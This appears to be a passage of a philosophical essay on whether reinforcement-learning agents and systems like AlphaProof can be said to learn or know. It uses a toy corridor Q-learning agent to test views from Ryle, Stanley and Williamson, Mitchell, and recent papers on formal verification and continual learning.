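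In 2018 *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI* proposed to build Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons into an RL algorithm. The starting point is the actor-critic method, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates values. After each step, the critic's error,

δ = R + γv(S′) − v(S),

adjusts them both. Here R is the reward, and v(S) and v(S′) are the critic's estimates for the old and new states. In the proposal, every unit has both a policy and a value function, and units pair up at random so that one acts while the other evaluates. Four units can form six such pairs. This is meant to copy Brandom's game, whose players both make claims and keep score of other players' claims.

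The proposal leaves out the giving of reasons. In Brandom's game, a player who is challenged has to defend what she said, whereas δ is a number that makes the actor more or less likely to repeat an action, and the actor has no way to answer it. The proposal also treats a policy as a set of commitments, so in the corridor, going right from A would commit the agent to going right from B, where it would be next. But the policy only describes what the agent will do, and the agent wouldn't be breaking a commitment if it turned left. The paper leaves the design of commitments and entitlements to later applications and reports no experiments. A language model that has to revise its proof when another model objects to a step is rather closer to Brandom's idea.

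Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that a second model's approval does not justify a claim. They discuss agents that send questions to software tools and treat the answers as observations. This is reasonable when the tool is a database or a sensor, but if it is another language model, the system has only exchanged one generated statement for another, and a weakly supported claim comes back looking like a fact. They call this semantic laundering and compare it to a Gettier case, because the claim may be true even though its apparent support is unconnected to what makes it true.

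They define the warrant of a claim as the observations behind it and the rules of inference that lead from them to the claim. A step adds warrant only if it brings in new observations or new rules whose correctness someone has established externally, so passing a claim through a tool is not enough by itself. They also offer a proof that circular justification is inevitable in any system that mixes the statements of agents and tools, accepts every tool's result as an observation, and lets generated statements affect what it may assert.

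The warning is good, but the proof doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It shows that one generated statement can affect the standing of another. Two human witnesses can support each other's statements in the same way, and we don't call that circular if the second had her own way of noticing a mistake.

Suppose 80% of a model's proofs are correct, and a second model accepts 95% of correct proofs and 10% of incorrect ones. Out of 100 proofs, it accepts 76 correct ones and 2 incorrect ones, so about 97% of the accepted proofs are correct, and its approval is good evidence. If the second model instead misses every error the first one makes and accepts everything, the figure stays at 80% and its approval is no evidence. Romanchuk and Bondar hold that a better model can't help, because by their definition a generated statement always has weak warrant. Their paper argues from definitions and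 includes no experiments, so it doesn't provide the error rates a reliabilist would want.

Under their distinction, a proof that passes Lean's check has gained real support, because Lean applies rules that people established independently of the model. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the Navier–Stokes result.

That support applies to the formal statement, and someone still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so one can prove that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n. The proof is valid, but a reader who took the statement as ordinary arithmetic, where the answer is −1, would believe something false because of it. When Leech and colleagues wrote about OpenAI's October 6 results, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched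 the original problems.

A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In December 2026 OpenAI released six manuscripts on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is roughly that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The manuscripts also argue that there are infinitely many. A reader who believes this larger claim because "Lean checked it" has a justification only for believing that one counterexample exists.

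## Skill, knowledge and the meaning of "learning"

AlphaProof can prove a theorem, but it has no argument for its estimates of how long the rest of a proof will be. It learned those estimates and its choices of tactics from reward, and it seems natural to call the result a skill. The corridor agent has a much smaller skill of the same kind. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu write that neural-network learning "can be viewed as producing" knowledge-how, while their own method is meant to produce propositional knowledge. If an RL agent gains knowledge-how, it comes to know something, so a person who thinks that all learning is acquiring knowledge can say that the agent learns.

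### Ryle on skill

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the distinction between "knowing how" and "knowing that" famous in the 1940s. He was attacking the idea that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then following it. He pointed out that people can also consider rules well or badly, since they can think of the wrong rule, or of the right one too late. If considering a rule well meant considering another rule first, nobody could ever begin. So there must be some intelligent action that doesn't depend on considering propositions first.

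One of Ryle's examples could almost describe reinforcement learning. A boy who has never heard or read the rules of chess watches other people play, and notices which of his own moves they accept and which they reject. In time he plays correctly, though he still can't state the rules. Ryle thought the boy knows how to play.

Ryle didn't count everything that performs dependably as intelligent. He excluded a clock that keeps good time and a circus seal that does its tricks without a mistake. A skilled person is also ready to notice her lapses and correct them. In a mere habit, each performance copies the one before, whereas in an intelligent practice "one performance is modified by its predecessors".

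By this test, the corridor agent does better while it is learning than after an engineer has frozen it. If someone removes the reward, the learning agent lowers its entry for going right from B the next time it reaches the end, but the frozen agent keeps going right forever. Ryle would presumably say that the frozen agent has only a habit, even though the two agents made the same moves until the reward disappeared. That may be too strict, because a pianist whose brain injury stopped her from improving would still know how to play the pieces she could play before.

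Ryle also thought that a skilled person applies standards to what she does and doesn't just happen to meet them. The corridor agent compares its estimates with what happens, but it can't evaluate how it compares them. Its step size of 0.5 suits a corridor where nothing is random. That step size would be a poor choice where the reward varied, but the agent would never change it.

In *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, Thalmann (2026) separates a thin sense of knowing how from a thicker one. He writes about an imagined neural network, not an RL agent. In the thin sense, a system knows how to do something if it can reliably succeed at it in suitable conditions, and Thalmann accepts that the network can do this within the range of its training. The thicker sense comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. A blind man who has mastered his stick attends to the pavement, not to the pressure of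 the stick on his palm, but he relies on that pressure as a clue to something that matters to him. Thalmann denies that a network relies on anything in this way, because it has no body, nothing can go badly for it, and its output means something only to the people who use it.

He adds that a network gets information about the world only through texts, labels and measurements that people have already selected. This isn't true of the corridor agent, which produces its own data by moving about. The rest of his case does apply to it, since its update rule uses the reward but nothing suggests that the agent would mind getting 0. That is a good reason to think the agent's skill is very unlike a person's from the inside, but a weaker reason to deny that it has a skill, because people usually find out whether someone knows how to swim by watching her in the water.

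### Whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that

In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued, against Ryle, that knowing how to do something is knowing that something is the case. They started from grammar. To know where to buy a newspaper is to know, of some place, that one can buy a newspaper there. In the same way, they argued, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride a bicycle.

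An obvious objection is that Hannah might watch a cyclist go past while a friend tells her, correctly, that *that* is a way for her to ride a bicycle. She would then know this and still fall off. Stanley and Williamson replied that to know how to ride, she must also think of that way of riding under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly as something for her to do. They compared her to a man who sees in a mirror that somebody's trousers are on fire but doesn't realize they are his own, and so doesn't think of the fact in a way that lets him act on it.

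They also replied to Ryle's argument about considering rules. Someone who opens a door by turning the handle acts on her knowledge that turning it will open the door, but she doesn't consider that proposition first. If people can use propositional knowledge without considering it, Ryle's regress does not arise.

If Stanley and Williamson are right, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu can't easily keep their concession about knowledge-how. The corridor agent would know how to reach the goal only if it knew that going right from each cell is a way to reach it. So either the agent has propositional knowledge, or it has no knowledge-how. The problem extends to people, since hardly any cyclist can give a cogent argument that her way of balancing is a way to ride a bicycle. If knowing how to ride consists in knowing this proposition, and knowing a proposition requires an argument one can state, then hardly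 anyone knows how to ride a bicycle. Anyone who requires stated reasons for propositional knowledge therefore needs something like Ryle's distinction.

Their view only partly favours the agent, because propositional knowledge normally involves belief. There is only a weak case that the corridor agent believes that going right leads anywhere, since its entries combine the layout of the corridor with the value of reaching the end. There is a stronger case for an agent such as R-Max, which records separately where each action leads.

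Philosophers have tested the two views on cases of luck, since luck might destroy knowledge of a proposition and leave a skill intact. Stanley and Williamson imagine Bob, who learns to fly in a simulator. His instructor is a malicious impostor who has put a randomizing device in the controls and intends to give bad advice. By chance the device changes nothing, and through incompetence the impostor gives the right advice. They think there is a good sense in which Bob doesn't know how to fly. Yuri Cath disagreed in 2011 and offered his own case. Charlie learns to change a light bulb from a manual whose author deliberately filled it with wrong instructions, but in Charlie's copy alone, a printing error happened to replace the instructions for changing a light bulb with correct ones. Cath thinks Charlie now knows how to change a light bulb, although luck prevents him from knowing that this is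 the way to do it.

The robot that trained in a faulty simulator, and found its dock only because a cleaner had moved it, is a similar case. It didn't know that going right leads to the dock. It seems more accurate to say that it knew how to get to the right-hand end of a corridor, where the dock happened to be, than that it knew how to get to the dock. It went straight to the dock, but it would have gone to the wrong end if the cleaner had put the dock back. Charlie's method, however, works on nearly any light bulb, so Cath's case is better evidence for Ryle's distinction than the robot is.

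Psychology also offers some limited evidence. In 1962 Brenda Milner reported on a patient known as H.M., who could form almost no new memories of events. Over three days he got much better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he didn't remember doing it before. So a person can gain a skill, as the corridor agent does, without keeping any record of the training. But people can also still know a fact after forgetting where they learned it, so H.M.'s amnesia doesn't show that his skill involved no propositional knowledge.

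Other philosophers reverse the reduction and treat knowing that something is so as a kind of knowing how. *Knowing That as Knowing How: A Neurocognitive Practicalism* takes this approach. On such a view, someone who knows that Vienna is the capital of Austria can say so when asked, correct a friend who says Salzburg, and get off the train at the right place to visit the parliament. The corridor agent can only go to the end of the corridor. It can't tell anyone the way, or use the layout to stay away from the end as soon as the reward turns negative. It would therefore have a very small part of the ability that makes up knowing where the corridor leads.

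### How AI researchers use "know"

Researchers in reinforcement learning mostly use the word without taking a side on any of this. Silver and colleagues, who define knowledge as information internal to the agent, count some of it as innate. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it can learn about lions. Learning becomes necessary when the world contains more than an agent could know from the start. A child born in the Arctic will need to know about polar bears and ice, and one born in Africa about lions and savannah. The definition suits their purpose of asking what information an agent must contain to collect reward. By this definition, a table typed in by hand contains the same knowledge as a trained one, except that the knowledge is innate.

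Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, calls the definition vague and unsatisfactory even for its own purpose. An agent can be full of false or irrelevant information and still act reasonably well, because something outside it keeps it from going wrong. If a gate stopped the corridor agent from ever turning left, it would reach the goal whatever numbers were in its table. Glukhov considers requiring the information to be true and relevant, but objects that truth and relevance often depend on the agent's function and environment, so a single reward would no longer explain everything. The objection is fair for relevance. But whether going right from A leads to B doesn't depend on the agent's function, so Silver and colleagues could add truth to their definition without giving up much. The mistaken 0 for going left would then no longer count as knowledge.

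Glukhov also describes RL as a return of behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by an organism's history of rewards and punishments. Silver and colleagues had denied this because an RL agent can build and use an internal state. Glukhov answers that even B. F. Skinner, the most radical behaviourist, never denied that organisms have internal states, but gave them only a secondary role. The comparison matters for the word "know" because a behaviourist has little use for the difference between an agent that acts correctly and one that also represents something correctly. In the Sokoban experiments, researchers changed the agent's moves by changing its stored route, which is a good reason to keep that difference.

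Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, has a narrower slogan in his lecture slides: "to know is to predict experience". The entry 0.45 is a prediction of discounted reward, so by this standard it is at least a candidate for knowledge. A frozen policy that stores only "right in A, right in B" makes no predictions, so it would know nothing, although it contains information in Silver and colleagues' sense. The slogan fits mathematics less well, since knowing that there are infinitely many primes does not obviously mean predicting any experience.

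Alexander explains "know" as "act as if it knows" in an argument about whether an agent could know its own program. In the argument, an environment shows the agent a program and rewards it for acting differently, at every step, from an agent that runs that program. If the program is the agent's own, it can't do this, because whatever it does is what the program does. But if it knew that the program was its own and that it was an agent, which together imply that the program always produces an action, it could safely run the program, see which action it produces, and take a different one. Since this is impossible, Alexander concludes that the agent can't know both facts.

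The argument only concerns what the agent could do, so a loose sense of "know" is enough for it. That sense wouldn't work as a general account of knowledge, and Alexander doesn't offer it as one. How a person acts on what she knows depends on what she wants. If she knew the goal was on the right and wanted to avoid it, she would go left. And the agent in his arithmetic example acts exactly as if it knew on the turn when it answers 3 by luck.

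Some philosophers attribute knowledge just as broadly. Azzouni (2020) argues that the usual conditions on knowers hold only in special cases, and that children, simple animals and even devices can know things. Someone who accepts this still has to distinguish the lucky 3 from the correct answers the agent gives billions of turns later.

### The corridor under different definitions of learning

According to Kodelja, David Hamlyn thought that learning had to involve gaining knowledge, and that the resulting changes in behaviour had to come from that knowledge. Knowledge-how doesn't obviously help the corridor agent to meet this second requirement. If its skill just is its new tendency to go right, the skill can't explain that tendency. Hamlyn was reacting to a much wider definition from psychology, on which learning is any change in an organism's behaviour as a result of experience. The corridor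 agent meets that definition, but so does a man who limps after falling downstairs, and we wouldn't say he had learned to limp.

Israel Scheffler held that learning that something is so involves coming to believe it, but not necessarily coming to know it. On this view, the agent can learn something without being right or having reasons. It must still come to believe something, though, and belief is one of the things this agent is least likely to have. Scheffler's view does give a sensible answer about the mistaken 0 for going left. The agent hasn't learned anything false there, because the 0 was in its table from the start.

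In AI, learning is usually defined in terms of behaviour. Arthur Samuel, who wrote a program in the 1950s that learned to play checkers better than he did, is often credited with defining machine learning as giving computers the ability to learn "without being explicitly programmed". Kodelja points out that this definition isn't in the 1959 article that people cite for it. Samuel wrote there that he wanted to program a computer to behave in a way that we would describe as involving learning if a person or an animal did it.

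By that standard, the corridor agent learns, since we would certainly say that a rat had learned if it came to run straight to its food. But this assumes we are right about the rat. Hamlyn thought that conditioning a creature does not teach it anything, at least in the sense of "learning" that applies to people, so Samuel's definition gives him no reason to change his mind.

Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook definition is more exact. A program learns from some experience, with respect to a class of tasks and a measure of performance, if its performance at those tasks, by that measure, improves with the experience. Applying this to the corridor requires choosing a measure. The most obvious is the number of moves the agent took in each training episode, but by that measure it never improved, because it happened to go right every time and so took two moves in every episode, including the first.

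A fairer method is to stop after each episode, switch off learning and exploration, and see how the agent performs when it chooses at random between actions with equal entries. Suppose that going left from A leaves it in A. Before any training, every choice is random. If *a* and *b* are the average numbers of moves to the goal from A and B, then

a = 1 + a/2 + b/2 and b = 1 + a/2,

which gives a = 6 and b = 4. After one episode the agent always goes right from B, so b is 1 and a falls to 3. After two it goes right from both cells.

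| Episodes of training | Average moves from A to the goal | Error in Q(A, right) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.675 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.281 |

If we count moves, the agent makes three quarters of its total improvement from A in the first episode and has nothing left to learn after two, except what it might discover if the corridor changes. If we measure the error in its entry for A, it has learned nothing after one episode and never finishes learning. Mitchell's definition allows both answers because it defines learning only relative to a measure.

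It also covers some things that don't look like learning. A program may run faster the second time because the computer has kept its files in memory. Its speed has improved with experience, but we would hardly say the program has learned to run faster.

Kim and Kang object that performance can't show which probability a machine has learned. Suppose a bet on a coin pays 10 for heads and 6 for tails. An agent that thinks the coin is fair, and counts payoffs at face value, values the bet at ½ × 10 + ½ × 6, which is 8. Another agent thinks that heads has a probability of only ¼, but it counts every payoff on heads double and every payoff on tails at two thirds. It values the bet at ¼ × 20 + ¾ × 4, which is also 8. The two agents assign the same value to every other bet on the coin, so they always make the same choices. Even if the coin is fair and they choose well, their choices can't show that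 either has learned that it is fair. Kim and Kang conclude that Mitchell's definition fails for learning probabilities. But their theorem covers only tasks that consist of choosing well, and Mitchell could instead measure performance by the accuracy of the estimated probability.

Kim and Kang's own theory requires a machine to be correct most of the time and assured of it. Q-learning would find this harder to meet than it first seems, because they deny that converging on the truth with probability 1 amounts to learning it, so the convergence theorem wouldn't help the agent. They also reject Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory, on which a machine can learn a concept if enough examples make its error as small as we like using reasonable computing resources. The theory assumes that the examples come independently from one fixed distribution, and Kim and Kang argue that a machine would first have to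 learn that distribution, which makes the definition circular. This seems too strict, since the assumption can hold even if the learner knows nothing about it. A simpler difficulty in RL is that the agent's examples depend on its own moves, so they don't come independently from a fixed distribution.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise the field for treating learning as finding a solution and then stopping. They would like researchers to treat it also as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving and may never reach an optimum. The choice of step size shows the difference. With steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the entry for going right from B is the average of all the rewards so far. If the reward disappears after ten successful trips, the entry takes ten unrewarded trips to fall from 1 to 0.5. After a thousand successful trips, it takes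 a thousand. With a fixed step size of 0.5, it takes one. The shrinking steps guarantee convergence in an unchanging corridor, but they also make the agent slower and slower to respond to a change.

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) compared two versions of Q-learning in a small grid world with ten different layouts of walls and rewards. At every step the layout had a one in a thousand chance of changing, and the agent couldn't observe which layout it was in. Over 250 runs, Q-learning with a fixed step size of 0.1 collected more reward than Q-learning with a step size that shrank to zero.

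They also define an agent that never stops learning. The definition is relative to a chosen set of simpler agents, which they call a basis. They prove that any agent's behaviour is equivalent to switching between the members of some basis as its experience grows, and they regard this implicit search as the mark of learning. An agent is a continual learner, relative to a basis, if it never settles on one member for good. For the corridor, a natural basis is the four fixed policies that go left or right in each cell. If we ignore exploration, the agent settles on going right in both cells. It has then stopped learning, even though its numbers go on changing, because the definition concerns only its behaviour.

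Relative to a different basis, an agent that can't change at all can be a continual learner. Suppose the basis contains only two policies, one that goes right in A and left in B and one that does the reverse. A frozen agent that always goes right matches the first policy in A and the second in B, so it switches between them on every trip and never settles on one.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that whether an agent counts as learning depends on the basis. They reply that any definition of continual learning will need some arbitrary point of reference, and that in practice the engineer's design supplies one, such as a neural network of a certain size whose weights can vary. This is a reasonable answer for someone comparing designs, but it means that behaviour can't show whether an agent is learning until somebody has decided what counts as behaving in one fixed way.

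### Two senses of "real learning"

Kodelja traces the dispute to two meanings of "real". The claim that machine learning isn't real learning could mean that it isn't learning at all and the name is misleading, just as a wooden decoy isn't a duck. It could also mean that machine learning falls short of the highest form of human learning, just as a man who jogs on Sundays does run but may not be a real athlete. Kodelja reads Bringsjord and his co-authors in the second way. On that reading, he accepts their conclusion but adds that machine learning is still learning, at the level of animal learning and the lower forms of human learning.

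This reading fits the 2018 definition well but *Learning Ex Nihilo* less well. In that paper, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu write that most of what AI researchers call learning "is nothing of the sort", which sounds much more like a remark about decoys.

To show that machines do learn, Kodelja starts with the simplest version of Samuel's checkers program. It learned by rote, storing the positions it met with their scores, and soon played the openings well but the middle game badly. He argues that if this is real learning, as human rote learning is, then more advanced programs learn too. But one of his footnotes mentions Hamlyn's view that even rote learning requires understanding what is going on. A girl who memorizes a poem in a language she can't read at least understands that she is memorizing something, and the checkers program did not. So someone could still deny that the simplest program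 learned, though, as Kodelja says, this would go against how psychologists and most philosophers use the word.

Learning also probably can't be ranked on a single scale. AlphaProof produces the kind of justification that Bringsjord and his co-authors reserve for the highest learning, but unlike a rat, it can't find its way around a corridor. We would have to decide which ability matters more before ranking AlphaProof above or below the rat.

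### The dispute without "learn" and "know"

William James told a story about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel clinging to the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. James said that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being to the north of the squirrel, then the east, the south and the west, but he doesn't if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

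In 2011 David Chalmers turned this idea into a test. The two sides stop using the disputed word and try to find a sentence without it that they still disagree about. If they can't find one, their dispute was only about the word. Here they have to give up "understand" and "genuine" as well as "learn" and "know", or they could have the same argument in different words.

For the corridor agent after three episodes, there isn't much left. Both sides can agree that its table began with zeros and now contains 0.45 and 0.875, that it goes right because of those numbers, that going right does lead to the reward, and that it can't give an argument for anything. If one person calls this learning and another doesn't, neither of them expects the agent to do anything different as a result. But about RL agents more generally, they could still disagree about these questions:

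- Should engineers build systems that can give an argument for each result, or is it enough that a system performs well in tests?
- When conditions change, does a system that has arguments cope better than one that has only trained numbers?
- Do any of the states inside a trained network describe the world, or do they only steer the agent's moves?
- Can one state be evidence for another in a system that has no conscious experience?
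- Can learning from reward, which people share with animals, eventually produce the kinds of reasoning that animals lack?

Experiments can help answer several of these questions. Researchers could move the goal and compare a Q-learning agent with one that reasons from a record of the layout, and they have already begun to test what the states of trained networks do. Silver and colleagues conjecture that the answer to the last question is yes, while Bringsjord and his co-authors define real learning to exclude anything that relies only on capacities that animals have. AlphaProof gives Silver and colleagues limited support, because it was trained on text and human proofs before it learned from reward.

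What engineers should build depends partly on the system's purpose. Nobody needs a Go program to explain its moves, but a doctor might reasonably refuse to follow a program that recommends an unusual dose and can't explain why. Definitions of knowledge affect these choices because, as Kearney and Pilarski argue, they influence what researchers measure when they evaluate an agent.

One use of the word "know" is also hard to replace. Edward Craig argued in 1990 that people have the concept of knowledge because they need to pick out good informants, whose word they can take. He distinguished informants, who tell people things, from mere sources of information, such as a tree whose rings reveal its age. An engineer who read the corridor agent's table to find the goal would be using it much as she would use the tree's rings. A three-year-old who says that her brother is in the garden is an informant.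 A language model trained by reinforcement learning also answers questions in sentences. Two people could agree about how it was trained and how often it is right, but still disagree about whether to take its word or to interpret its answer for themselves, as they would an instrument reading.
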